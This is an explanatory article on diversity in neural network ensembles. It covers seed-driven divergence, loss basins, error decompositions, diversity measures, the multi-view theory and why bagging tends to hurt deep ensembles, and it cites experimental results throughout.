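# Diversity in Neural Network Ensembles: Random Seeds, Subsampled Data and Checkpoints from a Single Run

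## What is ensemble diversity, and why does it matter?

An ensemble is a set of trained models whose predictions are averaged into one answer. Researchers have built ensembles of neural networks since at least the early 1990s, and the practice remains common because the average is usually more accurate than a single member and because disagreement among the members can indicate that an answer is unreliable. Both benefits depend on diversity, meaning differences among the members' predictions. If every member makes the same mistakes, the average makes them too. The practical problem is to get enough diversity without making the members less accurate or doing many full training runs.

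### Seeds, checkpoints and the loss landscape

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using many adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights, starting from random values. At each step, an algorithm runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes a number called the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift.

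A neural network starts training with random weights, the algorithm shuffles the examples, and many training recipes also distort images at random or switch off random parts of the network. A random-number generator makes all these choices, and the random seed is the number that starts it. Running the same code on the same data with a new seed produces a different network. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty language models, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs behaved largely alike overall, with some exceptions. But models with similar overall scores can still make different mistakes. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, note that repeated training can yield models that differ significantly on single inputs, and ensembles benefit from these differences.

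A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at some point during training. One run can produce a single checkpoint at the end or dozens along the way, and each is a working network.

Researchers describe where training ends up using a loss landscape, in which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill on this landscape, which has millions of dimensions instead of a map's two. The landscape has many low places, and different seeds generally lead to different ones.

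A basin is a region of this map where a straight line can join trained models without the loss rising. To test whether networks A and B share a basin, one can blend their weights in steps, from all A to all B, and record the loss at each blend. *BUMP* (2026), following earlier work, defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks share a basin.

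Networks trained from separate seeds normally fail this test. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) notes that the straight line between two such networks passes through a region of high loss, although a curved low-loss path exists for every pair anyone had tried. In contrast, *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) reports that if two networks share an initial stretch of training, usually about the first 10%, and then see the data in different orders, a straight low-loss line still joins them at the end.

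Researchers use the word "basin" in different ways. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) places two solutions in one basin because a curved path joins them. The stricter definition, which *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) made formal, requires a straight path. It is more useful for ensembles, because nearly all networks would share a basin under the looser one. But the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, and researchers have removed the barrier between two networks just by reordering the neurons of one to match the other, which leaves its predictions unchanged. So a barrier between two networks does not prove that they predict differently.

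### What averaging does to the error

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that most later work uses as its baseline. The method trains M networks (five by default) on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and data shuffling. For a new input, it averages the probabilities the networks give to each label and picks the label with the highest average. Prediction therefore takes M times as much computation as with one network.

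For predictions that are numbers, the gain from averaging has an exact expression. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for a true value y, member predictions f₁ to f_M and their mean f̄,

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_m − y)² − average of (f_m − f̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, which is their average squared difference from the ensemble mean. For example, if the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts their mean, 10.5. Each member differs from it by 2.5, so the spread is 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which matches (10.5 − 10)². To see why this holds in general, note that each member's error is its difference from the mean plus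 the mean's difference from the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the result, because differences from a mean sum to zero and the cross terms vanish.

Since the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble never does worse than its average member under squared error, though it can do worse than its best one. If the spread is zero, the ensemble gains nothing, and as Krogh and Vedelsby put it, a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They also pointed out that measuring the spread doesn't require the true answers. A large spread on some input proves that the members' average error there is large, but a small spread doesn't prove that the error is small, because the members may all make the same error.

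More spread is not always better, because the two terms on the right move together. Anything that increases the spread among the members is likely to make each of them worse. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of small networks, with 20 hidden units each, and larger networks, with 100, on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were clearly more diverse, but their ensemble performed worse because the larger networks were so much better individually.

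### How correlation limits the gain

A second formula says how the gain grows with the number of members. Suppose that each member's prediction at some input varies with variance s² (from one training to the next), and that any two members have correlation ρ. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon derive the variance of the average by counting terms. The variance of a sum of M predictions contains M variances of size s² and M(M − 1) covariances of size ρs²; dividing by M² gives

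ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

More members shrink the second term towards zero and do nothing to the first, which is a floor. With s² = 1 the values are:

| Members | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Two members at correlation 0.3 do better than any number of members at 0.8. The table also shows why ensembles tend to stay small. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), which applies the same formula to forecasts of stock returns, gives the gain from adding one member to an ensemble of M as (1 − ρ)s²/(M(M + 1)). At correlation 0.3, the gain is 0.35s² for the second member and about 0.02s² for the sixth.

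The comparison between the columns assumes that the members are equally accurate on their own, and methods that lower the correlation often break that assumption. If the less correlated members are also noisier, an average of five at 0.3 has lower variance than an average of five at 0.8 only until their individual variance reaches about 1.9 times that of the more correlated members. For two members at 0.3 against an unlimited number at 0.8, the threshold is about 1.23 times. Averaging also does not remove bias, the error that remains when one averages over all possible trainings, because the average of the members has the same bias as they do.

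The ρ in the formula is the correlation between two members' predictions over repeated draws of the training set, with a new pair trained on each draw. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns against confusing it with the correlation between the members of one finished ensemble. Members that differ only in their seed are all affected by the same chance features of their training set. This shared variation accounts for ρs² of the variance, and adding more seeds does not reduce it. Averaging over seeds removes the remaining (1 − ρ)s², which comes from the randomness of training itself.

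### Measures of diversity

For classifiers, the simplest measure of diversity is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict different labels. It can be computed without the correct labels, but it doesn't reflect how confident the models are. Two models that give a label probabilities of 51% and 49% can disagree, while two that give it 51% and 99% agree.

Disagreement also rises when models get worse, because weak models have more mistakes to differ on. Researchers therefore divide it by the error rate. Fort and colleagues compare one model with a reference model and divide their disagreement by the first model's error rate. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, divide the average disagreement between pairs of members by the members' average error rate. They proved that, under a mild condition, the relative improvement from a majority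 vote cannot exceed this ratio. If members err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 2%, the ratio is 0.2, so the vote can remove at most a fifth of the errors, leaving an error rate of at least 8%. In their experiments, networks big enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to have a ratio below 1 and gained consistently less from ensembling than smaller networks did.

Other measures use the full probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence of two predictions is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from their midpoint. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare five language models on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts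 among the models with at most three from any one. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but its forecasts were further from those of the other leading models, and dropping it from the best mixture lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the remaining models could replace either. With so few questions and no error bars, the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

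Mutual information extends the idea to a whole ensemble. It is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. With natural logarithms, entropy is zero for a certain answer and about 0.69 for a fifty-fifty one. The mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, with entropy 0.69, while each member alone has entropy 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both members give 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) use the same quantity in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, where they call it generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. With only two members, it equals the pairwise version.

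### Why the identity fails for accuracy

The squared-error identity does not hold for classifiers when disagreement takes the place of spread. Suppose three members label a picture "cat", "cat" and "dog". If the animal is a cat, the members' average error is one third and the majority vote is right, so the ensemble's error is one third lower than the average. If it is a dog, their average error is two thirds and the vote is wrong, so the ensemble's error is one third higher. The disagreement is identical in both cases. Wood and colleagues proved that when the score counts right and wrong labels, the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the true label, whatever rule combines the predictions.

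Diversity can make a majority vote less accurate. In contrived cases, the vote errs twice as often as the average member. Theisen and colleagues rule these cases out with a condition they call competence, which requires, roughly, that narrow wins for the right answer are at least as common as equally narrow wins for wrong ones. A competent ensemble never does worse than its average member, and the condition held on every task they checked, so the danger is mostly theoretical. Still, a higher disagreement score is not by itself evidence of a better classifier.

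Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, falls in between. Wood and colleagues give an exact identity for it, but only for ensembles that take a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities (the same as averaging the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). Deep ensembles normally take the plain mean, for which Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, prove that the ensemble's loss is at most the members' average loss minus a diversity term that depends on the probability each member gave to the true label.

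### Two kinds of uncertainty, and three ways to differ

Diversity also matters because people treat it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which more data or knowledge could remove. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs has epistemic uncertainty about a picture of a bird. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and remains however much data is added, as when a photograph is too blurred to show which animal is in it.

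The entropy calculation above is the usual way to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. When both members predict 0.5, the doubt counts as noise, because each has learned that the case is a toss-up. When one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the doubt counts as epistemic, because the training data did not settle the question. This works only if the members differ as widely as the evidence allows. Networks that share a blind spot will agree on a wrong answer, and their mutual information will be near zero. A related problem is that separately trained networks are not draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over all models that remain plausible given the data, so Bernardino and Aparicio decline to treat disagreement as a calibrated probability of error.

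An ensemble's diversity depends on how its members are made to differ. Changing the random seed gives each member its own starting weights and data order, while all of them train on the full dataset. Subsampling trains each member on a different subset of the data. In bagging, each subset is a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, that contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Checkpoint ensembles take all their members from a single training run, often one whose learning rate falls and rises in cycles, so training the whole ensemble takes about as much computation as training one network.

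## How do different random seeds produce different models?

Chance enters a training run in several places, and training then amplifies small differences so strongly that it often hardly matters where they began.

### Where chance enters a training run

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) separate five sources of randomness, four of which come from the seed: starting weights, data order, random changes to images (data augmentation) and random switching-off of parts of the network (dropout). Data order matters because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the direction that lowers the loss on the whole dataset, so a new order produces a different sequence of errors.

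The last source is hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Because of rounding, the last digits of a sum depend on that order. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. No seed controls this effect, so researchers can only switch to a repeatable mode, which in this case ran about 15% slower. When Fort and colleagues repeated runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, the trained networks made different predictions on a GPU but always identical ones on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

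Summers and Dinneen compared the sources of randomness by varying one at a time and training 100 networks for each. They trained 14-layer ResNets, a standard design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks reached about 90% accuracy.

| What differed between runs | Disagreement between two networks | Accuracy gained by averaging two |
|---|---|---|
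| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Data order | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| GPU rounding | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Last digit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 1.82 points |

The rows are almost identical. The networks that varied in everything disagree no more than the rest, so the sources don't each add their own share of difference. They look more like different triggers for the same process. The same was true of a small language model, where two networks disagreed on 17.3% of predictions whether they differed only in starting weights or only in dropout and similar random operations.

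### How a small difference grows

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data (an epoch), the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished near 90% accuracy, but their predictions still differed.

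To see why this happens, follow a small difference d in one weight between two otherwise identical runs. At each step, both runs subtract the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. Their slopes differ by about hd, where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight changes. After the step, the difference is therefore

d − ηhd = (1 − ηh)d

With many weights, the same holds along each of the landscape's main directions of curvature. Where the landscape curves gently upward, h is positive and the factor is below 1, so the runs draw together. Where it curves downward, h is negative and the factor is above 1, so the runs separate. They also separate where the upward curve is so steep that ηh exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Three epochs in the experiment above took just under 300 steps. If a difference grew by 5% per step,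 300 steps would multiply it about 2.3 million times.

With the usual loss, a linear model's loss landscape is a single bowl, so it has no ridges. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

The formula applies only to the early growth, while d is small. After that, the training examples widen the gap. Once network A labels an image correctly and with confidence, that image barely changes A's weights. If network B still gets it wrong, the image continues to change B's weights, so the two networks end up learning from different examples in the same training data.

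In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained 20-layer ResNets for varying lengths of time, copied each one, nudged the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. At the very start of training, nudging a single weight was enough to leave a loss barrier between the finished copies. Nudges of the same size 0.5% of the way through training left much lower barriers, and halfway through, only nudges about a tenth the size of the starting weights left any. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might, but the result suggests that the copies learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons reordered.

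Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, as it would with a constant growth factor, and that it was nearly the same for small and large nudges. So the formula explains why runs begin to separate but not how far apart they end up.

Summers and Dinneen found that training stays sensitive to randomness for longer. They trained networks identically for some time and then let one source of randomness vary. Test accuracy varied from run to run almost as much when this began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start. The two findings are compatible, because a single nudge disturbs training once, while a new data order disturbs every later step. Accuracy can also vary without any barrier between the networks, since two networks in one basin can still differ on individual examples.

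Training settings also affect this sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues found that runs were more stable with larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a longer warm-up (the opening phase, when the learning rate gradually rises). Runs were less stable with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage overfitting, and with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Even the most stable combination they tried did not remove the barriers caused by nudges at the start of training.

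### Starting weights against data order

Researchers who separate the two main parts of a seed, the starting weights and the shuffling of the training data, disagree on which matters more. Fort and colleagues found that both add diversity to image classifiers, and that starting weights add more. Shuffling added more diversity at higher learning rates than at lower ones, because each batch moves the weights further.

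Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the opposite order in language models with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They trained five models varying both the starting weights and the data order, five varying only the starting weights, and five varying only the data order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. With five runs each, these estimates are uncertain by about a third of their value, so their ranking means little. But the two sources of variation do not look independent, because independent contributions of 0.0076 and 0.0072 would combine to about 0.0105, well above the observed 0.0082.

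In ensembles, varying only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the gain from varying both, and varying the data order helped more.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal. Kim and colleagues shuffled the data once per run and reused that order in all 16 epochs, so members with different data seeds each repeated a different sequence throughout training. Summers and Dinneen, who found no difference between the sources of randomness, reshuffled before every epoch. The language models also had very strong weight decay. At the peak learning rate, it removed about 0.5% of each weight per step, enough to halve a weight in under 150 steps if nothing replaced it. The initial weights therefore decayed away early and could affect the final model only by influencing the course of training. Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement between labels,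 while Kim and colleagues measured the loss of the ensemble. These explanations are untested. Reshuffling every epoch in the language-model experiment would show whether data order still has the larger effect.

Newer work on language models also finds that both starting weights and data order matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in the same order, still varied widely on benchmarks when only their starting weights differed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses 160-million-parameter models from the *PolyPythias* collection to track how much each kind of text contributes at each stage of training. The broad pattern held across seeds, but it may have shifted somewhat more with data order than with starting weights. One 410-million-parameter run in the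 collection failed to learn properly, so the seed can occasionally affect whether training succeeds as well as which mistakes a model makes.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the two parts act separately. Yang and Park trained small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then trained them further on a new geometry task and tested them on combinations of cities that the new task had not included. Across 278 seeds, losses after the first stage were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%.

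Yang and Park then took ten seeds and paired every set of starting weights with every data order. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights did on average with other data orders (correlation −0.12), or how well its data order did on average with other starting weights (0.02). The best seed's starting weights averaged only 15% with the other orders. Each pairing had a single run, and the score measures later learning, not ensemble gain. Still, the outcome seems to depend on the combination of starting weights and data order, as one would expect if small differences of any kind can redirect a run.

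### What averaging over seeds can gain

Kim and colleagues also measured how much seed ensembles can lower the loss when training text is limited but computing power is not. On 200 million tokens, larger single models with the usual settings eventually overfit. With much stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size toward a limit of 3.43, following the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. They fitted the same kind of curve to ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, with N as the number of members.

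| Models trained on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single 300M model | 3.57 |
| Estimated limit for one ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Estimated limit for ever more 300M models | 3.34 |
| The same, with members retuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Estimated limit for ever more, ever larger models | 3.17 |

The 0.09 gap in loss between the second and third rows corresponds to about 9% more probability on the actual next token, on (geometric) average. An ensemble of three members already beat the limit for a single model. The part of the ensemble's loss above its limit fell roughly as 1/K for K members, like the shrinking term in the variance formula. Rerunning the single-model fits with other seeds moved the estimated limits by at most 0.02, so the gap is probably real. Small members are not always better, though, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit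 than a single model made ever larger.

The retuned members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each did worse alone, with a loss of 3.71 against 3.57, but the ensemble improved because its members were more diverse. Kim and colleagues average the members' log-probabilities, and Wood and colleagues proved that the cross-entropy loss of such an ensemble is exactly the members' average loss minus a diversity term. As the number of members grows, that term approaches 3.57 − 3.34 = 0.23 for the original members and 3.71 − 3.27 = 0.44 for the retuned ones. Overfitting therefore raised each member's loss by 0.14 and the diversity term by 0.21. The retuned limit of 3.27 is extrapolated from ensembles of up to five members, but the same extrapolation gives about 3.33 for eight members, close to the measured 3.32. Choosing the settings that work best for a single model can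 therefore give a worse ensemble.

Running an ensemble of eight takes eight times as much computation as running one member. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another model, can remove most of the extra computation. Kim and colleagues generated text from the eight members, mixed nine parts of it with one part real text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. It reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best single model and beats the 3.43 limit for single models trained on the real text alone. Averaging the members' weights instead of their predictions gave benchmark scores close to chance, as one would expect if the members lie in different basins.

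The gain extends beyond the loss on web text. On three question-answering benchmarks, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher than the best single model with ordinary weight decay. Kim and colleagues also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing open model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.8% for one of them and 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. All of these models are small. The estimated advantage was about as large with 1.6 billion training tokens, the most used in the from-scratch experiments, as with 200 million, but commercial models train on far more text.

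### The multi-view theory

The growth of small differences explains why networks end up different, but not why averaging them should give better results. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10. All ten fit their training data almost perfectly, and their test accuracies were close together, averaging 71.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so none had trained badly. Their ensemble reached 76.9%. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead trained the sum of the ten networks as one model, it scored only 68.9%, below a single network. The gain therefore came from training the networks separately, not from the ensemble's size. Kim and colleagues found a similar result in language models, where the loss of ten jointly trained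 networks was only 0.02 lower than that of a single one.

The proposed explanation is that most examples contain several features, or "views", any one of which is enough to label them. Once a network has learned one view, it labels nearly all the examples correctly and stops learning others.

A classifier of cars and cats can recognise a car by its wheels or headlights, and a cat by its ears or whiskers. In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of images show both features of their class, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second, and every image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the wrong class. A network whose random initial weights are slightly better aligned with wheels learns wheels first. It then labels 90% of car images correctly, and these images almost stop influencing its weights. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn headlights, so it memorises them from incidental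 details. Training accuracy is 100%, but test accuracy is 90%, because memorising doesn't help with new cars that show only headlights.

Another seed may give a network that learns headlights. It also scores 90%, but it fails on different cars. The network that recognises the visible feature gives a strong signal and the other responds only to the faint trace, so their average gives the right answer. If each network learns each feature with probability one half, the ensemble misclassifies an image with one feature only if no member learned that feature. The expected error of M networks is 20% × (1/2)^M, which is 10% for one network, 5% for two and about 0.6% for five.

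Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this. They assume many classes with two features each, all features at right angles, correct labels, and a small share μ of examples in which one feature is almost absent. The network has two layers, and training uses the whole dataset at every step with a very small learning rate, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness. Under these conditions, a single network fits the training data perfectly and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The average of a modest number of networks has an error of at most 0.001μ, and so does one network distilled from that average. A network trained further to imitate one other network of the same kind has an error of at most 0.26μ, because it learns the other network's features as well as its own.

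The experiments partly support this. Heat maps of ten ResNets show that they rely on different parts of the same car images. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave networks only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. In one setup, the average accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while that of their ensemble fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%, as expected if different channels carry different sufficient features. The theory also implies that ensembling distilled networks should help less, because they have already learned most of the features. Ten distilled ResNet-34s had an average accuracy of 73.6%, and their ensemble reached 75.6%, no better than the original ensemble.

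A large ensemble gain on data with no multi-view structure would count against the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this using inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, with labels set by a fixed rule or network, and found that averaging over seeds generally did not improve accuracy. The language-model results are weaker support. Kim and colleagues offer the theory as an explanation for them, but they measured loss, which averaging can lower just by cancelling random variation, whether or not the members learned different features.

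The size of the gain on real images is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Under the proof's assumptions, averaging removes nearly all test errors, but on CIFAR-100 averaging the ten ResNets reduced the error by less than a fifth, from 28.3% to 23.2%. Missing views can explain some of the errors, but most must have causes that the members share, such as ambiguous images or features that no seed finds.

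The experiments also do not support the theorem's claim that the starting weights alone decide which features a network learns. If that were true, two networks whose starting weights differ only in the last digit of one weight should almost always learn the same features and gain almost nothing from averaging. Summers and Dinneen found that such networks gain as much as networks with unrelated starting weights. Networks with the same starting weights but different data orders also gain as much, a case the theorem does not cover. A looser version of the theory could fit these results. Networks may learn different subsets of the useful features, with the instability of early training helping to decide which ones.

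## Why does training each member on a subsample often make the ensemble worse?

A new random seed changes how a network learns, but every member still trains on the same data. In bagging, each member trains on its own bootstrap sample. Bagging works well for decision trees, but in most experiments with neural networks it has made the ensemble less accurate.

### Why bagging suits decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests. To predict whether borrowers will repay a loan, the usual algorithm tries every available test, such as whether income is above 30,000, and keeps the one that best separates the people who repaid from those who didn't. It then repeats the search within each group. Replacing a few borrowers in the data can change the first test, and then all the later ones change too.

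The tree-building algorithm has no randomness, so running it ten times on the same data builds the same tree ten times, and averaging identical trees gains nothing. Bootstrap samples make the trees differ. Each tree is a little worse because it has seen less data, but trees vary so much from sample to sample that averaging more than makes up for it.

Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging in 1996, concluded that it helps unstable learners, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change, and does little for stable ones. Neural networks are very unstable, so bagging should help them, and a bagged ensemble does usually beat a single network. But the members of a deep ensemble already differ because of their random seeds, and each one trains on all the data.

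Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every ensemble member on the full dataset. They argued that bagging is a good source of diversity for a learner with no randomness of its own, such as one whose training problem has a single best solution. A neural network can reach many different solutions, so training on a bootstrap sample may reduce accuracy without adding diversity the ensemble lacked. The paper also mentions a result by Geurts and colleagues that even tree ensembles can do without bagging if the algorithm chooses its splits randomly enough.

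### How much data each member loses

Suppose a dataset has n examples, and a bootstrap sample consists of n random draws with replacement. The chance that one draw misses a particular example is 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n miss it is (1 − 1/n)^n, and the chance that the sample contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

If we draw n examples with replacement from a training set of n, the chance that the sample includes a given example is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 65.1% for 10 examples and 63.4% for 100. For large n, the logarithm of (1 − 1/n)^n is close to n × (−1/n) = −1, so the chance of a miss approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, and the chance of inclusion approaches 63.2%. The sample still has n entries because about 18% of the original examples appear twice and about 8% appear three or more times.

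Splitting the data into five folds and leaving a different one out for each member discards less of each member's training data. The table compares the methods on a dataset of 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| How the members differ | Distinct examples per member | Examples that two members share |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 50,000 (100%) | 50,000 (100%) |
| Five-fold splitting | 40,000 (80%) | 30,000 (60%) |
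| Bootstrap samples | about 31,600 (63%) | about 20,000 (40%) |

The low overlap in the last row makes bagged members differ, but the low count beside it means that each member trains on fewer unique examples. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items* (2016) treats this loss as equivalent to a smaller training set, since repeated examples add little. For some classifiers they add nothing, because the class boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it.

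Under Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, an ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. Bagging therefore helps only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the average error. If members trained on all the data have an average error of 10 and a spread of 3, their ensemble has an error of 7. If bagging raises the average error to 13, the ensemble improves only if the spread rises above 6. Adding members doesn't remove the bias that comes from training each one on too little data.

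### Seeds against bagging

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared three kinds of ensemble. In the first, the members differed only in their starting weights. In the second, they shared their starting weights but trained on different bootstrap samples. In the third, they differed in both. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR ensembles had four members and the ImageNet ensembles five, and each figure in the table is the mean accuracy of three trials.

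| Task and network | One network | Seeds only | Bagging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Ensembles that varied only the random seed did best in every row, by at least 1.8 points, and the standard deviation between trials was never above half a point. In the last row the bagged ensemble did worse than one network trained on all the data, although Lee and colleagues write that every ensemble beat its single model. Adding different starting weights to bagging changed the results in the first three rows by about half a point or less. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that almost any difference between runs is enough to produce the full amount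 of divergence. The last row is an exception that Lee and colleagues do not explain.

Lee and colleagues also measured oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one member labels correctly. On CIFAR-10 it was 89.9% for both seeds and bagging, but the bagged ensemble's ordinary accuracy was 2.3 points lower, so averaging the members' predictions lost the right answer more often. They suspect that bagged networks are too confident when they are wrong, which lets one bad member outweigh the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because oracle accuracy also fell by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6 in the last row of the table.

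These networks are weak by later standards. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, repeated the comparison with stronger networks and in more settings, including film reviews (IMDB) and retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease (EyePACS). They trained 10 to 50 networks for each setting and drew ensembles from them. For both kinds of ensemble, they weighted the members' predictions using examples the members had not trained on. For the seed ensembles, an equal-weight average did almost exactly as well.

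| Task and network | Best single network | Seed ensemble | Bagged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.1% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 74.5% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| EyePACS, ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 91.1% | 89.4% |

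In all seven settings, bagging did worse than training every member on the full dataset. It kept about half of the gain from ensembling in four of the five CIFAR rows. In the remaining CIFAR row and on EyePACS it kept none, so the bagged ensemble did no better than a single network trained on all the data. The difference was small only on the film reviews.

Bagging leaves about 37% of the training data unseen by each member, and those examples can serve as a test set without holding out any more data. For any two members, about 13.5% of the data (0.368²) is unseen by both, which is enough to estimate how often they make the same mistake. Hauptvogel and Igel needed this information to set the members' weights and to prove a minimum accuracy for the ensemble. But they got stronger guarantees by training every member on all the training data and taking the test examples from elsewhere. For ResNet-20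 on CIFAR-10, they could guarantee 74% accuracy for the seed ensemble and 69% for the bagged one. The seed ensemble had the advantage of extra data, though, so bagging might still make sense where no extra data exist and a guarantee matters more than a point or two of accuracy.

### Is the missing data to blame?

A bootstrap sample omits some examples from the full dataset and repeats others. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct examples, 63% of the original, and no duplicates. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with bootstrap samples. They concluded that most of the harm comes from having fewer distinct examples, not from the repetition.

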